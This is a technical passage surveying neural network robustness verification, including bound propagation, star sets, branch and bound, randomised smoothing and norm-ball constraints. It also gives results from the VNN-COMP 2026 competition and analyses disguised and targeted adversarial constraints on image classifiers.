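*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018), which introduced CROWN, gives a formula for the last step. The minimum of a linear function a·x + c over an L-infinity ball of radius ε around x0 is a·x0 + c − ε‖a‖₁, where ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a's entries. In the small network, the margin is at least 2.5 − (x1 + 2) = 0.5 − x1. With x0 = (0, 0) and ε = 1, the formula gives 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. The calculation is fast because it needs no LP solver.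 Zhang and colleagues obtained a bound for a network of over 10,000 units in about a minute on one processor core.

The lower line for an unstable ReLU can be any line h ≥ αz with α between 0 and 1. The choice of α doesn't affect the small network's margin, which needs only upper bounds on h1 and h2. It would matter if the property required A never to fall below −0.5. Using the same α for both units gives A ≥ 2αx1, which is at worst −2α. With α = 1 the bound is −2, which is too low to prove the property, while with α = 0 it is 0, the true minimum of A.

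CROWN picks a slope for each unit by a fixed rule. *Fast and Complete* (2020) introduced the method now called α-CROWN, which instead searches for better slopes by following the gradient of the bound. Every allowed slope gives a valid bound, so the result is still valid if the search stops early, only looser.

### Star sets

Like a zonotope, a star set is a centre plus a weighted sum of parameters, but any system of linear inequalities can restrict those parameters. A star set can therefore represent the whole triangle for an unstable ReLU, including both lower sides. Computing the range of an output then requires an LP solver, which is slower than the arithmetic used for zonotopes and linear bounds.

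NNV, a verification tool from Vanderbilt University, mainly uses star sets. *NNV* (2020) explains that star sets are easier than ordinary polyhedra to pass through a weighted sum or to cut along a flat boundary. Cutting makes an exact method possible. At an unstable ReLU, the tool cuts the set into a part where the ReLU is active and one where it is inactive, then continues with both.

In the small network, the first ReLU cuts the square along the line x1 + x2 = 0, and the second cuts both halves along x1 − x2 = 0. On the four pieces, A equals 0, x1 + x2, x1 − x2 and 2·x1. The exact range of A is 0 to 2, so the margin is at least 0.5, which proves the network robust. However, the number of pieces can double with every unstable ReLU.

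NNV therefore also offers versions that need less computation. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) lists an exact method, an approximate one that keeps a single star, and a relaxed one that loosens the enclosure further to save time. All three are sound, but only the exact method is complete.

The results for the small network with b = 2.5 are as follows. The row for linear bounds uses α = 0.

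| Method | Range computed for A | Guaranteed margin | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0 to 4 | −1.5 | unknown |
| Zonotope | −1 to 3 | −0.5 | unknown |
| Linear bounds | 0 to 3 | −0.5 | unknown |
| Approximate star | 0 to 3 | −0.5 | unknown |
| Exact star | 0 to 2 | 0.5 | proven |

Approximate stars do no better than linear bounds here because both relax one ReLU at a time. The kPoly method, a later extension of DeepPoly, relaxes several ReLUs jointly. Relaxing both hidden units together would use the fact that z1 + z2 = 2·x1 is at most 2, which would limit h1 + h2 to 2 and prove robustness without any cutting. The computation needed rises steeply with the number of ReLUs in a group.

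### Branch and bound

Branch and bound splits a verification problem into cases, computes a bound for each, and splits again only where the bound is inconclusive. The usual split assumes that one unstable ReLU has a positive input in one case and a negative input in the other. That ReLU is then linear in each case, so it no longer adds any error. The proof for the small network with b = 2.5 goes as follows:

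1. Without a split, the linear bound on the margin is −0.5, which is inconclusive.
2. If x1 + x2 is negative or zero, then h1 = 0. A equals h2, which is at most 2, so the margin is at least 0.5. This case is settled.
3. If x1 + x2 is positive or zero, then h1 = x1 + x2. With h2 still relaxed, A is at most 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1, which can reach 3. The bound is again −0.5, so this case needs a split on x1 − x2.
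4. If x1 − x2 is also negative or zero, then h2 = 0. A equals x1 + x2, which is at most 2, and the margin is at least 0.5.
5. If x1 − x2 is positive or zero, A equals 2·x1, which is at most 2, and the margin is again at least 0.5.

The three settled cases in steps 2, 4 and 5 cover the whole square, so no counterexample exists. The exact star method needed four pieces because it also split the half that step 2 settled at once. In a larger network, settling a case early can avoid a very large number of further splits.

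With b = 1.5, the bound in step 2 would be −0.5, and the linear function reaches it at (1, −1). Running the network on that input gives A a score of 2 and the true label a score of 1.5, so the verifier has found a counterexample. A branch-and-bound verifier for ReLU networks is complete because, once it has split every unstable ReLU, each case is a linear problem that it can solve exactly.

The verifier can also split the input region, for example by cutting the square into smaller squares. This works well for networks with few inputs, such as the ACAS Xu networks. As the boxes shrink, more ReLUs become stable and the relaxations of the others tighten. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) reports that α,β-CROWN, a widely used verifier, can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a GPU.

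Each ReLU split adds a condition on the inputs, such as x1 + x2 ≤ 0. An LP solver can use this condition, but ordinary bound propagation, which computes fast linear bounds, ignores it and minimises over the whole square. If both ReLUs are inactive, then x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0. Adding these inequalities shows that x1 ≤ 0, but ordinary bound propagation still gives an upper bound of 1 for x1.

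Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, solved this by adding the split conditions to the bound with nonnegative weights β. In the example, x1 + x2 is never positive, so subtracting a nonnegative multiple of it cannot lower the expression being bounded:

x1 ≤ x1 − β1(x1 + x2) − β2(x1 − x2)

With β1 = β2 = 1/4, the right-hand side is x1/2, and the bound drops from 1 to 0.5. With both at 1/2, the right-hand side is 0, which is the exact limit. As with α, every allowed β gives a true bound, and the verifier uses gradients to improve β. Wang and colleagues found that branch and bound ran up to a thousand times faster with this method than with LP solvers.

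The α,β-CROWN verifier combines these techniques. It first tries α-CROWN on the whole problem, then starts branch and bound with β-CROWN if the result is inconclusive. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that the verifier bounds thousands of cases in parallel as large matrix multiplications. Its developers have since added cutting planes, extra inequalities that remove false points from the relaxation, and they use MILP for some smaller networks. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, borrows a technique from SMT solvers. When it rules out a combination of ReLU states, it records the reason so that it can skip other combinations that would fail for the same reason.

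### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis passes a whole set of inputs through the network and computes a region that contains every possible output. The tool then checks whether that region overlaps the outputs that count as failure. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) classes NNV, AI² and ERAN as reachability methods, MIPVerify as an optimisation method, and CROWN, Marabou and nnenum as search methods. CORA and PyRAT also do reachability analysis.

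Reachability analysis is a form of verification, since an enclosure of the possible outputs that contains no failure proves that no input fails. The two names partly reflect different research communities, and the tools now share most of their techniques. A lower bound on the margin is an enclosure of one output, and Marabou computes such enclosures throughout its SMT search. Reachability tools now also use searching and splitting. NNV's entry in the 2026 competition first tests sample inputs for a counterexample, then computes a loose star enclosure, and moves to tighter and finally exact ones if needed. CORA splits both inputs and ReLUs, and uses the property to discard parts of the input region that cannot contain a failure.

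The categories of verification method now overlap, as nnenum shows. Its main method is reachability with star sets, but Liu and colleagues classified it as search because it explores cases. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that its developers had also added bounds similar to those of DeepPoly and CROWN by 2025. The newer tool vibecheck, by some of the same developers, combines zonotopes, star sets, MILP, α-CROWN-style slopes and branch and bound.

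Back-substitution from a margin gives a bound for that margin only, while an output set from reachability analysis can be used to check several properties and as the input to a further calculation. For example, if a network steers a car, a tool can compute all possible steering commands, then all positions the car could reach, and then feed those positions back into the network for the next time step. CORA and NNV both support this analysis.

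### Layers and activation functions that the tools accept

An activation function is the nonlinear function that a unit applies. Exact encodings need functions that consist of straight pieces, such as the activation function ReLU or max pooling, a layer that keeps the highest of several neighbouring values. Convolutional layers, which apply the same weights across an image, can also be encoded exactly because they are linear. Average pooling is linear too, as are residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

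Smooth, S-shaped functions such as the sigmoid and tanh can't be divided into a finite number of exactly linear pieces, but verifiers can still bound them between two straight lines. Where the curve bends upwards, the line joining the ends of the range lies above it and any tangent lies below it. Where the curve bends downwards, the reverse is true. Zhang and colleagues worked out such lines for sigmoid, tanh and arctangent units.

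In the 2026 competition report by Ladner and colleagues, the developers of several tools describe what their tools support. The information on NNV's activation functions comes from the 2020 paper on the tool.

| Tool | Layers and network types | Activation functions |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Convolutional, pooling, residual, recurrent, Transformer, general computation graphs | ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, trigonometric functions |
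| PyRAT | Fully connected, convolutional, recurrent, Transformer | ReLU, sigmoid, softmax, floor |
| NNV | Fully connected, convolutional, recurrent, image segmentation, graph networks, networks defined by differential equations | ReLU, sigmoid, tanh |
| nnenum | Linear layers that the ONNX runtime supports, including convolutions; some residual connections | ReLU |
| Bright | Fully connected, convolutional | ReLU |

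Recurrent networks process a sequence step by step, and Transformers are the type of network behind most language models. Softmax turns scores into probabilities, and floor rounds down. ONNX is the standard file format for networks in the competition.

Other entrants give no such list, but their choice of benchmarks gives some indication of which networks their tools can read. CORA's developers entered it on fully connected networks with ReLU and sigmoid units and on residual image classifiers. NeuralSAT's developers entered it on every benchmark in the main track, including image Transformers with softmax. Entering a benchmark shows that a team expected its tool to read the networks, but it is little evidence of how many properties the tool could prove. Agate, an early-stage entrant, accepts most common ONNX operations but not those whose output size depends on the input.

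Marabou did not take part in 2026. Wu and colleagues list eight kinds of constraint that its complete solver handles exactly, including ReLU, leaky ReLU, maximum, absolute value, sign and rounding. Marabou also accepts sigmoid, tanh, softmax and products of two variables, but only through relaxations. For sigmoid and tanh, it can refine the relaxation step by step when it is too loose.

### Probabilistic certificates

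Randomised smoothing instead changes the classifier to make it easier to certify. Given any classifier f, the smoothed classifier g runs f on many copies of an input, each with random noise added, and returns the label that f gives most often. The noise on each input value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 how far an input can move without changing the label that g returns. Let p be the probability that f gives the most common label on a noisy copy, and q the probability of the runner-up. The label of g stays the same for every change whose Euclidean length (the L2 norm) is less than

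R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Since q is at most 1 − p, a common simplification is R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p), which applies if p is above one half.

The simplified formula follows from how much the clouds of noisy copies around the original and moved inputs overlap. Moving the input by a distance r shifts the whole cloud by r. In the worst case, this lowers the probability of the most common label from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). The label keeps its majority while this probability is above one half, which is true when r is below σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

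In the small network with b = 2.5 and σ = 0.5, about 99.36% of noisy copies of (0, 0) keep the label y. Φ⁻¹(0.9936) is about 2.49, so the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.49, or just under 1.25. A disc of that radius does not cover the square, whose corners are 1.41 from the centre. For a fixed ε, the radius needed to reach the corners grows with the number of inputs. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, certifying the whole L-infinity ball with ε = 8/255 would need a Euclidean radius of 1.74.

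Nobody can calculate p exactly for a real network, so the method estimates it from samples. Cohen and colleagues typically drew 100,000 noisy copies and computed a lower limit for p that holds with 99.9% confidence. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, this limit is only about 0.99993, so R cannot exceed about 3.8σ. The method abstains if the limit is one half or less.

The guarantee differs from a verifier's proof in two ways. First, it applies to the noise-averaged classifier g, and the original network f may still have counterexamples within the radius. Protection therefore requires using g, which takes many runs of f for every prediction. Second, the certificate can be wrong, with a probability of at most 0.1% per input in the setting above. The method works with any layers and activation functions because it only needs to run f.

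NNV and its Python successor, n2v, offer another probabilistic mode based on conformal prediction. It runs the original network on random inputs from the perturbation set and computes an enclosure that will contain the output for a further random input with a stated probability. Ladner and colleagues' report describes NNV's version as scaling better to large networks than NNV's star sets. The guarantee covers randomly drawn inputs, but an attacker does not choose inputs at random, and the output for a rare counterexample can still lie outside the enclosure.

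## Norm-ball constraints: where tests and proofs meet

Attacks and verifiers both work with norm-ball constraints, so researchers can run both on the same problem and compare the results. How well a verifier performs depends on which norm defines the ball.

### Four ways to measure a change

If d = x′ − x is the list of changes to the input values, there are four common measures of its size:

- L-infinity is the largest change to any single value, max |d_i|
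- L2 is the ordinary Euclidean length, √(Σ d_i²)
- L1 is the sum of all the changes, Σ |d_i|
- L0 is the number of values that change at all

L0 is not strictly a norm, because doubling a change leaves its L0 size the same. For images, researchers usually count changed pixels and let each one take any valid colour.

An L-infinity ball with a small ε permits a faint change to the whole image, while an L0 ball permits drastic changes to a few values. L1 and L2 balls limit the total size of the change, which an attacker can spread across the image or concentrate in a few values. *Auto-ART* tests L1 radii up to 10. Within that radius, an attacker could switch ten of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image from zero to full brightness, or change every value by about 0.8/255.

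Attacks are easy to adapt to a new norm. PGD needs a different step and projection, but each step still takes about one gradient computation. For an L2 ball, PGD follows the gradient instead of its sign, and scales the whole change down to length ε if it is longer. Some attacks suit a particular norm. *Auto-ART* uses FGSM, PGD and Auto-PGD for L-infinity, C&W and DeepFool for L2, and EAD for L1.

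Verifiers prefer L-infinity because its ball is a box, in which each input value has its own lower and upper limit. All the methods in the previous section except randomised smoothing can start from a box, and restricting pixels to valid values leaves it a box. Many verifiers support L-infinity robustness without any adaptation, as König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, notes. In the other balls, a large change to one value leaves less room for changes to the rest. The methods deal with this in different ways:

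| Method | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals, zonotopes | direct | enclosing box | enclosing box | one box per choice of pixels |
| Linear bounds | direct | direct | direct | direct |
| Star sets | direct | enclosing polyhedron | extra variables | one set per choice of pixels |
| MILP | direct | quadratic constraint | extra variables | one switch per pixel |
| Randomised smoothing | enclosing L2 ball | direct | enclosing L2 ball | enclosing L2 ball |

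Linear bounds adapt best to different norms because their last step only minimises a linear function a·x + c over the ball. For an L-infinity ball, the CROWN formula subtracts ε‖a‖₁. For an L2 ball, it subtracts ε times the Euclidean length of a, and for an L1 ball, ε times the largest absolute entry of a.

A tool that only accepts boxes must check far more of them as an L0 constraint allows more pixels to change. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so a one-pixel ball consists of 1,024 boxes. A two-pixel ball takes 523,776 boxes, and a three-pixel ball about 178 million. The VGG-16 benchmark in the 2026 verification competition includes queries that alter a single pixel, but its designer picked the pixel at random beforehand, so each query needs only one box.

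For L1 and L2, a box-only tool can replace the ball with the smallest box that contains it. A proof for the box also holds for the ball, but the box contains many inputs that the ball does not. The small network with b = 2.5 illustrates the loss. With radius 1 around (0, 0), the linear upper bound on A is x1 + u, where u is the highest value that x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 can reach:

- In the L-infinity ball (the square), u = 2, so A is at most 3 and the margin is at least −0.5.
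- In the L2 ball (a disc), u = √2, so A is at most 2.41 and the margin is at least 0.09.
- In the L1 ball (a diamond), u = 1, so A is at most 2 and the margin is at least 0.5.

The same method therefore proves robustness on the disc and the diamond, but it returns "unknown" if a tool first replaces either shape with the square.

For images the loss is much larger. Another setting in *Auto-ART* is an L2 ball of radius 0.5. The smallest box around that ball lets every colour value move by half its range, so it contains a uniformly grey image, whatever the original image. The network gives the grey image a single label, so it can't be robust on the boxes around two images of different classes.

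Until recently, the standard query language, VNN-LIB, was also better suited to boxes than to other norm balls. Ladner and colleagues report that version 1.0 could not express linear arithmetic constraints, which are needed to describe an L1 ball. Version 2.0 adds these and nonlinear operations, so it can also describe an L2 ball.

### VNN-COMP 2026

The 2026 competition had 24 benchmarks in its regular track, with 3,373 instances. Developers of the competing tools voted on the benchmarks, and a benchmark needed support from at least half to enter this track. Six more benchmarks, with 245 instances, formed an extended track. Most queries restrict the input to one or more boxes, though many of these boxes, such as the ones for ACAS Xu, are not norm balls around an image.

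Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits. In the regular track, these limits range from 20 seconds per instance for a sentence classifier to an average of 20 minutes for VGG-16. Each team chose one of three Amazon cloud machines of equal cost. Ten of the 13 tools ran on a machine with a 24 GB GPU, and the other three ran on one with 64 virtual processors and no GPU.

A tool gets 10 points for each correct verdict and loses 150 for each wrong one. The organisers then scale the totals on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, and they set negative totals to zero. A benchmark with 12 instances therefore counts as much as one with 1,080, and the highest possible score is 2,400.

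The organisers give a counterexample full points if its input satisfies the constraint exactly and its output misses the failure condition by no more than 0.0001. Only an exact counterexample can overturn another tool's "proven" result.

The regular track ended as follows:

| Tool | Score | Proven | Violated | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 |
| vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 |
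| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 |
| NNV | 1149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 1,991 |
| CORA | 1055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1,776 |
| Bright | 1000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 2,048 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 1,677 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 1,558 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 1,378 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 559 |
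| Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 254 |

α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the instances. It had also won in 2025, when only seven tools took part, according to that year's report by Kaulen and colleagues. The runner-up, vibecheck, was new. Its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming agent.

NeuralSAT solved 963 of the 1,080 instances in safeNLP, the sentence-classification benchmark, but 86 penalties for errors reduced its score for that benchmark to zero. If those 86 answers had been "unknown", NeuralSAT would have finished third, about one point ahead of PyRAT.

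The ranking also reflects tuning, because developers adapt their tools to the benchmarks. König instead ran eight older verifiers with their default settings on 79 published networks. In a test on ReLU networks for CIFAR-10, the verifier BaDNB solved 2,332 of 2,500 instances and α,β-CROWN solved 1,828. On the MNIST networks, α,β-CROWN solved more, with 2,247 instances to BaDNB's 1,188. König concludes that the leading verifiers complement each other, so someone with an unfamiliar network has good reason to try more than one.

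### Finding violations and proving their absence

SuperSimple runs PGD, then CROWN and α-CROWN, without splitting, so its results give a rough idea of what simple methods can do. It found 85% as many violations as α,β-CROWN (1,007 against 1,182), but only 27% as many proofs (544 against 1,982).

This comparison treats each verdict separately because the mix of verdicts depends mostly on the networks. In König's ReLU results for ε = 0.012 (about 3/255), the GPU verifiers together found violations in 2,262 instances and proved 102 robust on the CIFAR-10 networks. On the MNIST networks, they found violations in 128 and proved 2,180 robust. A tool that reports more violations than proofs may therefore have been tested on fragile networks.

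SuperSimple also solved instances in only 16 of the 24 benchmarks. On those 16, α,β-CROWN found 1,087 violations and 1,607 proofs, so SuperSimple's shares rise to 93% for violations and 34% for proofs. However, both tools found 662 violations in safeNLP. Without that benchmark, the shares are 81% and 32%.

The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks make proofs look harder than they usually are, because they exclude every image that plain CROWN could verify. On the remaining images, SuperSimple found 68 violations and α,β-CROWN found 71, but SuperSimple proved no instances, while α,β-CROWN proved 266. Without these two benchmarks, SuperSimple's share of the proofs rises from 34% to 41%.

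Other benchmarks make violations harder to find. SoundnessBench contains deliberately hidden counterexamples that PGD tends to miss. α,β-CROWN found 45 of the benchmark's violations, and SuperSimple found none.

Proofs aren't always hard, either. On a malware-classification benchmark, SuperSimple proved 120 instances, one fewer than α,β-CROWN. Unlike α,β-CROWN, SuperSimple ran without a GPU, and it might have proved more on other benchmarks with one.

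Even with these adjustments, a simple gradient search finds most of the violations that the best verifier finds, while most of the proofs need more than one round of bounding. A search only has to find one failing input, whereas a proof needs a bound that is tight enough everywhere in the ball. The figures are less informative about violations that are hard to find, because neither count includes those that both tools missed. α,β-CROWN left 209 instances unsolved, and some of them may have counterexamples.

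### Certified accuracy as an interval

The competition's Challenging Certified Training benchmark uses six image classifiers that Konstantin Kaulen trained to be easy to verify. To choose instances, he ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The last column below adds the percentage of images that timed out to the certified accuracy, which gives an upper limit on robust accuracy.

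| Network | Dataset and ε | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| Wide CNN-7 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |
| CNN-7 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49–36.83% |
| Wide CNN-7 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60–35.92% |
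| CNN-7 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.81–30.17% |
| Wide CNN-7 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.35–32.36% |

The wide CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 has the widest interval. Its 10,000 test images divide into four groups:

- 14.63% that the network gets wrong without any alteration
- 10.76% that it gets right but that have a known counterexample
- 60.28% that α,β-CROWN proved robust
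- 14.33% on which α,β-CROWN ran out of time

If every image in the last group has a counterexample, the network's robust accuracy is 60.28%. If none has, it is 74.61%.

At the same ε, the narrower network's certified accuracy is almost six points higher, but its interval lies entirely within the wide network's, so either network could be the more robust one. At 8/255, the intervals are less than 1.5 points wide, so the certified accuracy is close to the true value.

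Altogether, 2,994 of the 60,000 checks timed out, or about 5%. At 1,000 seconds each, these checks took 832 hours without producing a verdict. In their study of certified training, Kaulen and colleagues cut the time limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 to 100 seconds, and the set of networks with the best trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy stayed the same. For one training method at 2/255, verification time fell from 1,311 to 208 hours. They argue that researchers should aim for networks that are quick to verify instead of using ever longer time limits to certify a few more images.

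Kaulen and colleagues also warn that published certified accuracies may be too high for new images, because researchers commonly tune their training settings on the same test images that they later certify. When the team tuned on separate images, the trade-offs on the test images were always worse. Tuning on the test images inflates the average over the test set, but each certificate still holds for its own image.

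For the competition, Kaulen drew ten images per network, including three on which α,β-CROWN had timed out. With an average of six minutes per instance, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 instances: it proved 27 and found violations in 11. SuperSimple also found 11 violations but did not prove any instances.

### The gap between attacked and certified accuracy

The best certified accuracy in the table for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 35.49%. For the same dataset and ε, the top entry in the public ranking RobustBench, a very large network from 2024, has 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% ordinary accuracy. The second entry scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, but attacks adapted to that network lowered its accuracy to 73.10%, the figure RobustBench uses to rank it.

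Unproven cases on the certified network account for very little of the roughly 38-point gap between 73.71% and 35.49%. α,β-CROWN left only 1.34% of the images undecided. Even a perfect verifier could certify at most 36.83%, because the network misclassifies 42.81% of the images without any alteration and has a known counterexample for another 20.36%.

The other 37 points are a gap between two different networks, and it is uncertain how much their true robustness differs. RobustBench gives no certified accuracy for its top entry, so 73.71% is only an upper bound on that network's robust accuracy. Melis and colleagues found that verifiers often prove almost nothing about networks trained only against attacks.

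In a comparison of two networks with the same architecture, training for verification lowered accuracy under attack by about five percentage points. Much of the remaining gap to the top RobustBench network's 73.71% probably comes from size and training data, since that network is far larger and its developers added 300 million synthetic images to its training set.

Comparing both kinds of accuracy on a single network avoids this confusion. RobustBench focuses on networks tested by attack but also accepts verifiable ones. One of these, ranked 92nd out of 99, has 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack and 32.24% provable accuracy. The two figures differ by only 0.4 points, but the network's ordinary accuracy is low, at 44.73%.

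Attacked accuracy has also improved faster than certified accuracy. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, from 2018, scores 44.04% under AutoAttack, and the best attacked accuracy is now almost 30 points higher. Certified accuracy has gained only three or four points since the 32.24% of that verifiable network from 2020. Kaulen and colleagues tuned four certified training methods with equal care and found that the oldest still gave some of the best trade-offs at 8/255, though the newer methods were clearly ahead at 2/255.

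## Disguised constraints: the true label must come second

Under a disguised constraint, an output counts as a failure only if the network gives a wrong label and ranks the true label second, whereas a norm ball limits how far the input may move. Nagisetty and colleagues give the example of an airport system that identifies a wanted person from a picture. The system recognises the person in an ordinary picture, but a disguise may make it rank the right name second. In their other example, a handwritten 1 and 7 can look alike, so a tester may be most interested in cases where the network confuses them.

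Similar failures have occurred on shopping sites that identify products from photographs. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows two cases involving pictures with an added tag-like patch. The correct product dropped to second place on Taobao and out of the top two on JD.

### The constraint as inequalities

Let z_i be the logit of label i in a network with K labels. The wrong label j comes first and the true label y comes second if:

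- z_j > z_y
- z_y > z_i for each of the other K − 2 labels i

This makes K − 1 inequalities. Any of the K − 1 wrong labels can be j, so the full constraint has K − 1 alternatives joined by "or", and (K − 1)² inequalities in total. That is 81 inequalities with ten classes, compared with nine for ordinary misclassification, and 998,001 with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

Nagisetty and colleagues print a formula that compares the winning label with the remaining labels, but it should compare the true label y with them. As printed, the formula holds for every misclassified input. The inequalities above follow their verbal definition instead.

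The counterexample (1, 0) in the small network with b = 1.5 is disguised because A scores 2, y scores 1.5 and C scores 1, which puts the true label y second.

Verifiers can handle this constraint because every inequality in it is linear in the logits. *DNNV* (2021) proves that any "and/or" combination of linear inequalities splits into one sub-problem per alternative, each with a few layers added to the network. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) proves that these combinations also reduce to reachability questions. To prove that no disguised counterexample exists, a verifier must rule out all K − 1 alternatives.

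Standard gradient attacks don't control which label comes second. Raising the cross-entropy for the true label y can push y down to third place or lower, and a loss aimed at another label j doesn't control the order of the remaining labels. Nagisetty and colleagues therefore list AutoAttack and four other gradient attacks as unable to test the constraint, while their own tool converts it into a constraint loss. DNNF could instead rewrite the constraint so that an unmodified attack can test it.

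### Why the constraint adds little

The disguised constraint looks much stricter than ordinary misclassification, but inside a norm ball the two almost always have the same verdict. Take an original input that the network classifies correctly and another input that it misclassifies, and move from the first to the second in a straight line:

1. The logits change continuously along the way.
2. The true label y leads at the start but not at the end, so at some point another label, say A, overtakes it.
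3. At that point A and y are level. Unless a third label is level with them, all the others are lower.
4. Just past that point, A is first, y is second and the others are still lower. This is a disguised counterexample.

A norm ball contains the whole line, so if it contains an ordinary counterexample, it also contains a disguised one. The reverse is also true, because every disguised counterexample is a misclassification.

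In the small network, y always scores above C, so every counterexample is already disguised. Suppose instead that the logit of C were 1.8·x1. At (1, 0), A would score 2, C would score 1.8 and y would come third with 1.5. Along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 0), A overtakes y at x1 = 0.75, and C overtakes y later, at x1 = 0.83. At (0.8, 0), between those two points, A scores 1.6, y scores 1.5 and C scores 1.44, so y is second.

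The exception in step 3 is rare. If two wrong labels always had equal logits, y could drop from first place straight to third. Allowing ties in the inequalities removes this exception, because y then counts as second at the moment it loses the lead. The argument also fails for networks with discontinuous outputs, such as those with rounding or sign functions.

A tester can therefore run an ordinary attack and, if it succeeds, bisect the line between the adversarial input and the original until it finds a point where y is second. A verifier can check ordinary robustness, which involves K − 1 inequalities instead of (K − 1)².

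Nagisetty and colleagues don't restrict their experiment to a norm ball, and they start the search from a random input. Every valid image is therefore permitted, and these images also form a box. If the network gives any of them a label other than y, gradually blending the original into that image produces a disguised counterexample along the way. Disguised counterexamples therefore exist for almost any classifier that doesn't give every image the same label, so there is nothing to prove and only a search makes sense.

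Digital images complicate the argument because their colour values are discrete. An 8-bit colour value has only 256 levels, and the true label y may drop from first to third place in a single step. If the modified small network accepted only the values −1, 0 and 1, its square would contain nine inputs. The true label would come third on the three inputs with x1 = 1 and first on the other six, so the network would have ordinary counterexamples but no disguised ones.

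### The network's ranking as a measure of similarity

Without a norm ball, something else has to ensure that the altered image still resembles the original. Nagisetty and colleagues argue that the image does resemble the original "in some notion" if the network ranks the true label second, because the network then has fairly high confidence in that label.

Ranking second doesn't guarantee high confidence, however. If a network gives one label a probability of 99.9%, the second label has at most 0.1%. Relying on the network's ranking is also circular, since the test is meant to check whether the network's predictions are reliable. An image of random noise can satisfy the constraint if the network ranks y second.

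The constraint can count a correct answer as a failure. Suppose the original is a handwritten 1 and the search returns a clear picture of a 7. A good network would label the picture 7 and might well rank 1 second, which would satisfy the constraint.

The airport example also needs a limit on the input, such as allowing changes only where glasses or a false beard would be. The shopping examples already have such a limit, because only the patch changes and the rest of the photograph stays the same. With this kind of limit, the straight-line argument applies again, and requiring the true label to come second adds little.

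### Targeted and ordered attacks

Other output conditions do change the problem. A targeted attack aims for one particular wrong label, and the straight-line argument doesn't guarantee that this label ever gets the highest score. In the original small network with b = 1.5, A can get the highest score but C cannot, so every attack aimed at C fails.

*Adversarial Distillation for Ordered Top-k Attacks* (2019) extended the target to an ordered list of k wrong labels, chosen by the attacker, that the network's top k labels must match exactly. This requires K − 1 inequalities, of which k − 1 put the list in order and K − k keep all other labels below its last member. If the list could include the true label y, the disguised constraint would be the case k = 2, with any wrong label first and y second.

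*QuadAttacK* (Paniagua, Grainger and Wu, 2023) argues that an attack is harder to notice when it ranks the labels in a plausible order. In the paper's example, a network rates cancer risk from a mammogram, and the correct rating is "very high". An attack that produces the ranking "moderate, low, minimal" looks more natural than one that produces "low, very high, minimal".

Earlier losses could also undo progress toward the target ranking. Suppose the target list is 2, 3, 1 and the current ranking is 4, 2, 3, 5, 1. The three targets are already in the right order, but a loss that raises all of them relative to label 4 may produce 1, 3, 2, 4, 5. QuadAttacK works directly with the inequalities that define the target ranking. These are linear in the values that enter the network's last layer, so a solver can find the smallest change to those values that satisfies them all. The attack then uses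 gradients to adjust the image toward producing that change.

Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu (2025), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations*, solve directly for the change to the image, using a linear approximation of the network updated at every step. They tested their attack, RisingAttacK, on 1,000 ImageNet images with five random target lists for each list length k. With 60 steps on ResNet-50, it succeeded in 99.9% of cases for k = 1, 83.1% for k = 20 and 66.4% for k = 30. The largest change to any colour value rose, on average, from about 1.6/255 for k = 1 to 13/255 for k = 30. All these conditions have 999 inequalities, so the number of inequalities is a poor guide to how hard a condition is to satisfy.

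### Keeping the true label in the top k

Certified top-k robustness is weaker than ordinary robustness. It guarantees only that the true label stays among the k highest-ranked labels, so a disguised counterexample counts as a pass when k = 2. The small network with b = 1.5 is top-2 robust on the square, although it is not robust in the ordinary sense.

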